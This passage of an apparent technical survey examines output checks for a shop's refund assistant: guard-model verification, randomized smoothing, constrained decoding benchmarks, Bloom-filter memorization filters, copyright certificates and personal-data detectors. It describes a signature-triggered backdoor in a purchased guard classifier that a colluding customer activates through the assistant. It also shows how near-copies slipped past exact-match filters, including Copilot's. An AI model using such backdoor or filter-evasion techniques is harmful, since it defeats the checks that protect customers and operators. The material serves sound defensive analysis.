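z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above the blocking threshold, the guard model blocks every point in the box. The calculation is exact and needs only one pass through the coordinates, even for a model with billions of parameters.

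The researchers built boxes around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts. Verification failed in every configuration for all three models because the boxes contained points that the guard model would allow. Nobody can turn those points back into text, and some may not correspond to any text.

However, some of the 10,000 toxic texts had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box around all the vectors fails if even one of these texts gets past the filter, so running the guard models on the texts would have revealed the problem without any proof. The Llama model had caught all 100 toxic texts in a smaller test, but a larger sample was enough to find its mistakes.

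The boxes also described toxicity poorly. For the Llama model, a single box contained only 23% of held-out toxic texts. The researchers attribute this to the larger model spreading toxic texts across its vector space.

Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions and calculated how much of each lay above the threshold. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, which may not match real texts. BERT, for example, had caught 86 of the 100 toxic texts in the smaller test. Lowering its threshold raised the calculated figure to 100%, but only 63% of the texts it then flagged in that test were toxic.

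### Certificates for edited text

Other researchers start with a list of permitted edits instead of a region. Suppose the shop allows five replacements for each of the nine words in "Every penny you paid is on its way home". Counting the original words, this gives 6⁹, or about ten million, versions of the sentence. Interval bound propagation can check them all at once by drawing a box around the vectors for each word and its replacements. If the resulting bounds are tight enough, they certify that the classifier gives every version the same verdict. Casadio and colleagues list networks of around 100,000 parameters in their survey of this work.

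Random smoothing works on much larger models, including some with about a billion parameters. The filter classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. In one form, it hides all but k of the n words in each copy. If someone then replaces d words, the share of copies that show at least one replaced word is

q = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The other copies look the same as before, so their votes cannot change. If more than ½ + q of the original votes were to block the text, the filter must still block it. The certified radius is the largest d for which this holds.

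When each copy shows three words of the nine-word promise, replacing one word affects a third of the copies. A vote of more than five-sixths to block therefore certifies a radius of one word. Replacing two words affects 58% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the verdict. If each copy showed only one word, the radius could reach four words, but a promise would be hard for a classifier to recognize from single words.

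Real systems estimate the vote from a sample of altered copies. The studies in the survey used between 5,000 and about 30,000 copies and allowed a 0.1% to 5% chance of error. At 5,000 copies per reply, certifying ten thousand replies a day would take 50 million classifier runs daily. Some versions add noise to the vectors instead of hiding words. Their radius is a distance in vector space, so the embedding gap applies to them too.

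The number of words changed is a poor measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing. "We will refund your order in full" and "You will get all your money back" both have seven words, but they differ in six positions. A certificate that covers replacing one or two words in the first sentence doesn't cover the second. It does cover "We cannot refund your order in full", which has the opposite meaning and may need the opposite verdict. Allowing only replacements from a list of synonyms excludes such reversals but not subtler changes in meaning. Casadio and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing "good" with "best" could change whether one sentence follows from another.

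In Pinneri and Louizos's tests, a guard model judged two refusals differently. The refusals have different numbers of words, so no certificate for word replacement could have covered both.

### A classifier from an untrusted supplier

If the shop buys its classifier, it also has to consider deliberate faults. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows a secret change the classifier's verdict. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how a supplier could use digital signatures to add one to any classifier.

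A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, although anyone with the matching public key can check it. In simplified form, the supplier sells the shop this classifier:

N′(x) = "acceptable" if x contains a valid signature, and N(x) otherwise.

An auditor who tests N′ on any number of replies will see the same verdicts that the honest classifier N gives. To find a difference, the auditor would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. A common type of signature takes 128 characters in letters and digits, so it would fit in the shop's 200-character note after "Every penny you paid is on its way home." A customer working with the supplier could ask the assistant to repeat that sentence and add the signature as a "reference code". A rule against long codes would stop this crude version, but the supplier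 could choose a less obvious way to include the signature.

An auditor who inspects the classifier's weights might find the part that checks signatures. But for one family of training methods, which begin by choosing random features of the input, Goldwasser and colleagues built a backdoor that an auditor can't detect even with the weights, the architecture and the training data. The supplier runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random choices. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered choices from untampered ones.

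The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. This rules out a general method that works on every classifier, but some backdoors may still be detectable. The stronger construction also does not cover guard models trained in the usual way.

A valid proof about a region holds even if the supplier is dishonest. If every point in the region gets the verdict "false promise", the region contains no working backdoor. But undetectability limits what a verifier can prove. If an efficient verifier could produce such proofs over large regions for honest random-feature classifiers, it would have to fail on a classifier with a backdoor inside those regions, and the failure would reveal the backdoor. Since no efficient test can detect the backdoor, the verifier must usually fail on honest classifiers too.

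The stronger attack requires the attacker to control the random choices in training. A buyer could therefore supply the random numbers and repeat the training to check that it produces the same weights, but this would take about as much computation as training the classifier independently.

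## Experiments on what structured output costs and leaves unchecked

The refund shop would probably get constrained decoding from its model provider or from an open-source engine, and neither usually comes with a machine-checked proof. Only experiments can show whether these tools enforce the shop's schema, how much they slow the model down and whether they make its answers worse.

### How many real schemas the engines handle

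Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested four open-source engines and two commercial services. They counted how many schemas each tool accepted and for how many its output then conformed. Each cell below gives the two percentages in that order:

| Tool | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
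|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100 / 90 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | under 1 | under 1 |

The open-source engines all ran a Llama model with one billion parameters. OpenAI and Google ran their own models, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others. Outlines did badly on large schemas mainly because it exceeded the 40-second time limits.

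OpenAI's service refused most of the large schemas but almost always kept to those it accepted. For a filter this is a convenient way to fail, because the shop finds out before any customer does. XGrammar tended to fail in the opposite way. Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has valid and invalid examples for 45 groups of features. XGrammar let through an invalid example in 38 groups, and Guidance in only one. Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 groups, compared with 3 for XGrammar. An engine that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it leaves the rest to the model, and the shop gets no warning. (Geng and colleagues published the benchmark through the Guidance project, whose engine came out best.)

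Commercial services still reject some complicated schemas. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, sent 2,761 web-extraction requests to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their native schema modes. Excluding rate-limited requests, Claude's service rejected 4.5% of the simplest schemas and 91% of the most complex. When it accepted a schema, 99.9% of outputs conformed. GPT-5.6 rejected only two schemas, but 1.2% of its outputs broke the schema, rising to 16% in the most complex group. The researchers had turned off the "strict" setting, so the GPT-5.6 figures probably reflect the model's own ability more than any enforcement.

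In *ExtractBench* (2026), Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues tested how well six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extract data from 35 PDFs. When the schema was only part of the prompt, 107 of the 210 outputs were valid. When the providers' structured modes enforced the schema, only 77 were. The researchers suggest that enforcing a large grammar may use up some of the model's capacity, but 26 of the 30 lost outputs came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected. Enforcement also helped in some cases, such as research papers, where GPT-5.2 got 6% of the fields right without it and 51% with it.

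Some losses occur even when the schema is supported. *SO-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini models on about 1,200 samples whose schemas both OpenAI and Google supported, and plain prompting generally did better than the structured modes.

Delay is a smaller problem than it was. In Geng and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 16 milliseconds per token without enforcement. Outlines raised this to between 30 and 47 milliseconds, after several seconds of preparation for each schema. Guidance cut it to between 6 and 10 milliseconds, because it can fill in some tokens, such as required field names, without running the model. In July 2026, Arjmandi measured LLGuidance, the engine inside Guidance, at a median of 7 to 15 microseconds per mask on an SQL grammar. Preparation can still be slow. Outlines now uses LLGuidance for such grammars but took 14 to 22 seconds to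 prepare, which would be a nuisance for an agent whose schemas change between requests.

### Why masking changes the odds

Even an engine with a machine-checked proof changes how likely the model is to write each valid output.

Suppose the shop permits two decisions, "refund approved" and "claim refused", and each word is one token. A customer has sent in a bad claim, and the model puts most of its probability on refusing it. But its most likely wording is "refund refused", which the shop doesn't permit. The model starts with "refund" with probability 0.8 and "claim" with probability 0.2. After "refund", it gives "refused" a probability of 0.99 and "approved" 0.01. After "claim", it gives "refused" 0.9 and spreads the rest over words the shop doesn't permit.

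The checker allows "refund", because "refund approved" is valid. It then masks "refused", and renormalization raises "approved" from 0.01 to 1.

| Permitted output | Model's own probability | With masking | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund approved | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | 80% | 4.3% |
| claim refused | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 20% | 95.7% |

The shop approves four in five claims like this one, although the model assigned approval a very low probability. If the software always picks the most likely token, the shop approves them all.

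The last column keeps the model's own odds between the two valid outputs. To get it one token at a time, the engine would have to choose token v after text w with probability proportional to

p(v | w) × F(wv),

where F(wv) is the chance that the model, left alone, would go on to complete a valid output. Here F is 0.01 after "refund" and 0.9 after "claim". Masking treats F as 1 whenever a valid continuation exists, however improbable. As Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, point out, computing the ideal distribution exactly is generally impractical, because it means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

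The shop could avoid the calculation by letting the model write freely and trying again whenever the output is invalid. This gives exactly the ideal odds, but only 18.8% of attempts succeed, so a decision takes about five attempts on average. With a long JSON object and a weak model, it could take thousands. In this case, adding "refund refused" to the list would fix the problem with less computation.

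### Search, reweighting and retraining

Beam search, an older remedy, keeps several partial outputs and compares them as they grow, so a bad first token doesn't necessarily determine the result. The comparison works best using the model's original probabilities. After renormalization, "refund approved" scores 0.8 and looks like the better choice.

Other methods draw several valid outputs and reweight them to undo the distortion. Both approaches need extra computation for every request. Tuccio and colleagues move the work into training instead. For each input, their model writes three random outputs under the grammar and adds the best one from a beam search. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each candidate in two ways, without masking:

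- how probable the output is, given the input;
- how probable the input is, given the output.

The second score penalises outputs that are valid and fluent but lose the input's content. Training raises the probability of candidates that score above the average of the others, and it needs no human-written correct answers.

The researchers tested three tasks: turning English into sign-language glosses (written labels for signs), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. These are the results for the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, on each task's own 100-point scale:

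| Method | Glosses | Classification | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, most likely token | 34.2 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
| Masking with beam search | 39.0 | 38.5 | 59.0 |
| GrammarRL, most likely token | 57.0 | 39.4 | 57.8 |

Across three model sizes, GrammarRL scored an average of 9.8 points higher than plain masking. It did not always beat beam search, which scored 85.7 on names with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 78.7 for GrammarRL. GrammarRL also requires retraining whenever the grammar changes, which is awkward for a team that edits its schema every month.

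GrammarRL trains towards a target other than the ideal odds, so its better scores don't mean that it has restored them. Correcting the odds doesn't always help either. In a separate comparison, the researchers drew ten outputs per request, corrected them for the effect of masking and also applied the input-from-output score. This method did best on classification, at 44.2, but scored 30.2 on glosses, below plain masking.

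### Does the format make the answers worse?

A format could harm an answer by distorting it or by leaving the model no room to work it out. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) recounts that Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that telling models to answer in JSON, XML or YAML made their reasoning significantly worse, and that stricter formats did more damage.

Will Kurt, writing for the company behind Outlines, blamed poor prompts and badly designed schemas for Tam and colleagues' results. Geng and colleagues repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 80.1% without enforcement to between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, and no engine lowered the score on any task. But their JSON object put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, so the model could still reason in free text. The comparison also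 seems to measure how a mask affects a model that is already writing JSON, whereas Tam and colleagues asked whether using JSON was a good idea at all.

Fan tested the format itself on 100 competition-level maths problems. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for a detailed JSON object with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. A control prompt asked for the same details in ordinary prose. In a later test, the model reasoned freely and then copied its solution into JSON. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

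| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON | Reason first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 56.7 |

(The last column comes from separate runs, in which free reasoning scored 91.0, 89.0 and 59.6.)

Haiku scored 28 points lower with JSON than with detailed prose, so the length of the instructions can't be the whole cause. Much of its loss came from replies that hit the length limit, but GPT-4o-mini did just as badly with four times the space. Fan concludes that JSON hurts models working near the limit of their ability. This fits the results on the easier school problems, where JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points. It fits Haiku's result less well, because Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally good at the hard problems without the format.

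How much a format lets the model reason seems to affect accuracy more than the JSON syntax does. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only with the arguments of a function call, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. A light JSON mode with no schema lowered accuracy by 9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

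One result looks worse for schema enforcement. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to book 200 calendar meetings. Every output fitted the schema whether the format was enforced or only given in the prompt, but the share of correct bookings fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48% with enforcement. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a customer who had asked for 30.

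This is odd because a correct mask removes only invalid tokens, and the model was already writing valid objects without one. The engine may have enforced something extra, such as a fixed field order or spacing, and forced the model to write in an unfamiliar format. Ray finds that another small model's results changed with the choice of engine. If that is the cause here, the shop should compare its own engine's answers with and without enforcement before blaming the schema.

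Both sides of the dispute can accept the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely first and constrain its output afterwards. In Ray's smaller study of four models, this raised accuracy from 26.8% to 40.7%, and every output was still valid. CRANE, a 2025 design, does this within one grammar by adding rules that permit free reasoning. However, the schema doesn't restrict the reasoning text, so the shop has to remove it before the output boundary or filter it separately.

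### What a valid refund object can still get wrong

The three fields of the refund schema leave very different amounts unchecked. Suppose the right action for an order is "refund" and the right amount is $45:

| Field | Valid values | What can still go wrong | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: refund, escalate or reply | 3 | either of the other two actions | comparison with the eligibility check |
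| Amount: $0 to $200, in cents | 20,001 | any of 20,000 other amounts | comparison with the authorised sum |
| Note: up to 200 characters | about 10³⁹⁵ | a false promise in any wording | a judgment about meaning |

With fixed options, an error can only be one of the options, so the shop can work out in advance what each mistake would cost. The range on the amount caps an overpayment at $200. The note can promise a customer any sum, so it still needs a learned classifier or a person to check it. Enforcement can also make a poor model look better than it is. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark with three possible labels, notes that a model forced to pick a valid label starts from about 33% accuracy.

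Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured errors of this kind in restaurant ordering. Four open models turned 300 customer requests into JSON orders, and when the schema was enforced, every order fitted it. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders exactly right and accepted none that it should have stopped. Llama-3.1-8B got 36% right and wrongly accepted 8.3%. Gemma-2-2B got 2% right and wrongly accepted 41.7%, including an order of satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Enforcement reduced the two smallest models' wrongful acceptances by 3 to 5 percentage points.

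The requests were synthetic and the scoring was strict, so these aren't error rates for a real restaurant. The individual mistakes are more useful because they show that a tighter schema would prevent only some of them. Qwen3-30B accepted a burger with pineapple, which the restaurant doesn't offer. A schema listing the permitted extras would have made that order impossible. But if the model had already written "accepted", the mask would have pushed it towards another extra, and the customer might have got cheese. The same model accepted fries with cheese sauce from a customer who had said "No dairy for me". Both values are on the menu, and the mistake lies in the combination. Li recommends using ordinary code to check each order against the menu and the safety rules, and asking the customer when a check fails.

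Stronger models make such errors too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of the values exactly matched the reference answer. No model matched more than 83%. In a test with 115 meeting transcripts, turning on schema enforcement changed three models' accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

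These figures overstate the problem, because exact matching counts "United States" as an error where the reference has "American". Brach and colleagues had people check 100 outputs from GPT-5-nano, all of which fitted their schemas, against the source pages. The checkers changed 272 of 858 values, or 32%. This count also slightly overstates the errors, because the checkers replaced paraphrases with the original wording. Newer models probably get more values right, but a schema is no better at catching the errors they still make.

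### Names and types in generated code

The mask can still enforce some rules beyond grammar. The shop's assistant writes short scripts for staff, and a grammatical script can fail to run because it uses a name that doesn't exist. No fixed grammar can list the right names, since they depend on what the script has already defined. *Decode-Time Grammars* describes a system that updates the grammar as the model writes. Each new definition adds a name that later lines may use, and the system guarantees that generated code refers only to names available at that point.

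Type rules go further and restrict which kinds of value can appear together. Synchromesh, a system from 2022, enforces rules about both names and types during generation, according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey. Suppose a script has a record called `claim`, a number called `limit` set to 200, and a function `approve` that accepts a claim. The shop wants it to approve claims of up to $200:

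| Line the model might write | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| `if claim.amount <= limit approve(claim)` | grammar: the colon is missing |
| `if claim.amount <= limt: approve(claim)` | names: `limt` doesn't exist |
| `if claim <= limit: approve(claim)` | types: a record isn't a number |
| `if claim.amount >= limit: approve(claim)` | nothing |

The last line is grammatical, every name in it exists and every type is right, but it refuses the small claims and approves the large ones. A type system could catch this only if the shop wrote the $200 rule into the type of `approve`, so that the function accepted only claims already shown to be within the limit. The shop would then again have to write a specification, and the model would have to write code that a checker can verify.

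## Experiments on word lists and exact-match filters

The refund schema doesn't check the note. The easiest check to add is a search for forbidden strings, which a program can do exactly and quickly even with billions of strings on the list. Much of the evidence on this method concerns copied text. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, which can expose personal details or infringe copyright.

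In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022, revised 2023), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocks exact copies and then examined what still got through.

### Looking up billions of sequences

In their main test, Ippolito and colleagues used the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Storing all of it in a form that a program can search at every step would be impractical, so they used a Bloom filter, which records which strings belong to a set without storing the strings themselves.

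A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions, which are fixed calculations with random-looking results, assign each string a few positions in the row. To store a string, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look up a string, it checks whether all the bits at its positions are 1. Suppose the shop stores two banned phrases in a row of ten bits, using two hash functions:

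| Phrase | Positions | On the list? | Result of lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| will refund | 2 and 7 | yes | match |
| full refund | 4 and 9 | yes | match |
| thank you | 2 and 9 | no | match |
| on its way | 4 and 5 | no | no match |

"Thank you" is a false positive because the two banned phrases happen to have set both of the bits it hashes to. A Bloom filter never misses a stored string because nothing sets a bit back to 0.

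The false-positive rate can be chosen in advance. For N strings and a rate of p, the filter needs

m = −N × ln p / (ln 2)² bits.

A false-positive rate of 1% requires about 9.6 bits per string, however long the strings are. Ippolito and colleagues used this rate and stored sequences of ten tokens. Storing every such sequence in the Pile would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Because models mostly memorise repeated text, they kept only the sequences that occur at least ten times, which reduced the filter to 1.6 gigabytes. One processor core could do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

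These errors are tolerable in a blocklist, where a false positive only blocks something harmless, but they would be dangerous in an allow-list. If the shop stored its twenty approved replies in a Bloom filter, a false positive would let an unapproved reply through.

The researchers' method, MemFree, uses the filter to build a mask like the one in constrained decoding. If the model's next token would complete a stored sequence, MemFree masks that token and the model picks another. MemFree checks every ten-token sequence as the model chooses its last token, so no stored sequence can appear in the output, whatever the model or the prompt.

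### Near-copies that pass the filter

Ippolito and colleagues gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and had them write 50 more. The largest, six-billion-parameter model reproduced the original continuation exactly for more than 12,000 passages without the filter and for four with it. Those four passages occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so the researchers had not stored them in the filter.

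But the models often still wrote nearly the same text, although nobody had asked for a disguised copy. In one case, MemFree blocked the word "Wildlife" in the name of a government department, and the model wrote "Wildife" and continued. In another, it wrote "claims" instead of "claim". The filter requires only one different token in every ten, and most continuations needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens.

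The researchers measured closeness in two ways. One was edit similarity, which depends on how many single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The other was BLEU, a score from machine translation. Leaving aside a penalty for short outputs, it is

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of the output's words that also appear in the original, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. With MemFree, the score stayed around 0.6 for models of every size.

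The researchers counted a continuation as a near-copy if its BLEU score was above 0.75, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. By this definition, models without a filter copied up to twice as many passages as exact matching had found. The researchers warn that the threshold may count too many cases or too few. It can also be arbitrary. Replacing words 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of a 50-word passage with no repeated phrases gives a score of 0.76, which makes the result a near-copy. Replacing words 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 instead gives 0.73, which doesn't, although both versions keep 45 of the 50 words.

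*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) later measured the gap between exact and near-verbatim reproduction for individual passages. A model had about a 0.07% probability of reproducing one passage exactly, but about a 41% probability of reproducing it with at most five edits. For another passage, where a hyphen accounted for the difference, the probabilities were zero and 64%.

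Such changes may not matter to a court. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes a ruling that infringement "is not confined to literal and exact repetition".

### Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, has used exact matching. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Ippolito and colleagues turned this option on and asked for a famous function from a video game. Copilot did not complete it. When they changed the style of the request slightly, for example by using French variable names, Copilot produced the function in the same style. The filter no longer found a match, although the algorithm was unchanged.

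When prompted with the unaltered openings of widely duplicated files, Copilot also produced near-copies with changed capitals, small mistakes or different spacing. A change in spacing alone should not have been enough to get past the filter, since GitHub said that the filter ignored spacing. Ippolito and colleagues suspect that the filter treated tabs and spaces differently, but GitHub had not published the algorithm.

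They then tested GPT-3 and PaLM, two general language models, on texts such as speeches, song lyrics and software licences. Given the openings of 42 open-source licences, one version of GPT-3 continued 30 of them closely. When the openings were in lower case, it still continued 25, also in lower case. A case-sensitive filter would have missed those copies. Ignoring case would fix this, but a capable model can follow many other styles, and no list of adjustments can cover them all.

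These results date from 2022 and don't measure the current filter. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter still compares about 150 characters, now against an index of public repositories that GitHub refreshes every few months, so new code can be missing from the index. The documentation also states that matches typically occur in under 1% of suggestions, but that figure doesn't measure how many near-copies the filter misses.

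Some Copilot products don't block matching code. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the coding agent ignores the block setting and highlights matching code in its session logs. This helps developers who read the logs, but only after the agent has output the code.

### Certified limits on quotation

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, combined exact matching with rewriting. Their system, BloomScrub, works on a finished response:

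1. A Bloom filter holds every 25-character sequence from a collection of protected texts, with differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation removed. The system looks up each 25-character sequence in the response and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations.
2. If any quotation reaches a set length, a language model rewrites the response with instructions to change the quoted parts.
3. The system repeats both steps up to a fixed number of times. If a long quotation still remains, it can send a refusal instead.

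The researchers trained a Llama model on 28,000 New York Times articles and another on 10,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They then prompted the models with the openings of articles. The table shows the longest match with the true continuation, in characters, and a score out of 100 for answers to factual questions about the articles:

| Method | Times: longest match | Times: facts | CNN/Daily Mail: longest match | CNN/Daily Mail: facts |
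|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 542 | 47.9 | 314 | 27.7 |
| MemFree | 73 | 45.0 | 164 | 25.8 |
| BloomScrub, no refusals | 54 | 47.8 | 50 | 27.7 |

Rewriting alone left a quotation longer than 50 characters in 10.9% of the Times responses and 5.6% of the others. Turning on refusals reduced both figures to zero, so the guarantee depended on refusing roughly one Times request in nine. A limit of 100 characters would have required almost no refusals.

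BloomScrub certifies that no quotation from the listed texts reaches the set length. The certificate doesn't depend on the rewriting model being reliable, because the Bloom filter checks whatever that model writes. But it doesn't cover paraphrases, which the rewriting step is designed to produce. With the limit at 50 characters, a response could repeatedly copy 49 characters and change the next one, and it would pass despite being 98% identical to the original. A rewriting model is unlikely to do this, but the certificate doesn't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues describe non-literal copying as an open problem.

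A list also does nothing for works that nobody put on it. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, found that a MemFree blocklist cut a model's reproduction of listed works from 42% to 2% by one measure of recall, but notes that it gives no protection to unlisted ones. An alternative is to start from a safe model that never saw protected works, draw n drafts from it and send one, chosen by any rule. For any set E of outputs, such as all close paraphrases of a novel's first page,

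probability of sending something in E ≤ n × probability that the safe model writes something in E.

This holds because the system can send only a text that appears among the n drafts. It needs no list and covers paraphrases as well as exact copies. However, a safe model is hard to find. The largest suitable one that Vijayavallabh tested had seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and it is hard to show that its training data contained no protected text.

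Some certificates of this type guarantee nothing. Anchored decoding, another method, lets a stronger model shift the output away from what a safe model would produce, within a budget for each token. At its developers' setting, the budget for a 200-token response was 600 units. In the same units, the negative logarithm of the safe model's probability of producing a 50-token protected passage was typically 160. A budget above this figure allows the system to reproduce the passage with certainty. Vijayavallabh found that the certificate excluded none of the 758 passages tested.

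Methods that target non-literal copying have also had problems. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to memorise five novels and compared three defences. One used a learned classifier on the model's internal activity to refuse risky requests before the model wrote anything. With this defence, only one of 200 responses about events in the books was too similar to the original, but the system refused 84% of the requests. Training the model to prefer refusals over copying nearly eliminated exact copies, but 58% of the model's answers to permitted factual questions degenerated into repetition. This was much rarer with a second model. The similarity threshold in these tests was statistical, and the researchers stress that it is not a legal test.

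### Harmless text on the list

Exact matching can also block text that nobody would object to. Ippolito and colleagues looked up the reference answers to standard language tasks in their Bloom filter, and 88.6% of the reference summaries of US bills contained at least one match. Some matches were genuine but harmless, such as part of the name "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974". Many others were probably accidental. A 200-token text contains 191 ten-token sequences, so a 1% false-positive rate gives it an 85% chance of at least one accidental match. MemFree only changes the wording when it finds a match, but a filter that rejected the whole reply would be unusable at this rate.

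Matches were rarer in short answers, appearing in only 0.5% to 1.1% of answers in the three question-answering tasks. A shorter list also reduces matches, as with Vijayavallabh's blocklist, which covered only selected works and blocked nothing in 850 ordinary prompts. BloomScrub has trouble with long names, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is over 50 characters and can't be reworded without losing information.

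Lists of offensive or sexual words are harder to evaluate, because the same word can appear in abuse, a medical article or a film review. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers use to clean training data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and two learned classifiers. They also ran three guard models of about eight billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model.

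The audit used sentences from web pages, selected around mentions of gender or regional origin. All four filters left 257,210 of them unflagged. Each guard model judged between 3,921 and 10,800 of these unsafe (1.5% to 4.2%). About two-thirds of Llama Guard's verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the filters were not meant to detect. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's verdicts concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups, which three of the filters target.

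These numbers don't give the filters' error rates, because a guard model's label is not ground truth and the three models often disagreed. The audit also tested web text rather than model outputs, so it can't show how often any of these systems would fail when used to filter outputs.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

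A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

| | List of sexual terms | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.249 | – | 0.340 | 0.301 |
| MD-Judge | 0.498 | 0.340 | – | 0.604 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.504 | 0.301 | 0.604 | – |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more closely with a list of sexual terms than with Llama Guard. One explanation is that they respond to particular words and give too little weight to context. Another is that sentences with sexual terms often have sexual content, so a good classifier would agree with the list too. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to test the classifiers on harmless sentences that contain the terms and sexual sentences that don't.

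Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages don't give general false-positive rates. The students were deciding whether to remove text from a training set, and a shop might reasonably keep a sentence in its training data that it would never send to a customer.

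The errors were uneven across groups. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guard models also flagged transgender mentions more often. The list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

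### Personal data with and without a fixed form

The shop's assistant might also disclose personal data in a note. How well a list or pattern can catch it depends on the kind of data:

| Item in the note | What identifies it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| An email address | its format | pattern |
| A payment card number | its digits and often the words around them | pattern, checksum and context |
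| The customer's own name | the order record | exact match |
| The name of a neighbour who took in the parcel | the sentence | learned detector |

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, measured this difference on 100 synthetic résumés with 900 items of personal data. The regular expressions, with an exact search for the applicant's name, found 800 items, including every email address, phone number, street address and date of birth, but missed all 100 referees' names. Adding a small model that finds people's names raised the total to 900. The median time per résumé rose from 0.2 to 13.5 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a nine-second call to a language model.

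The perfect score should be treated with caution because the generator chose the referees from only five names and gave every résumé the same layout. The name-finding model also wrongly labeled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so the researchers added a list of words to ignore. They were redacting text before it reached a language model, but the same detectors could check the model's output.

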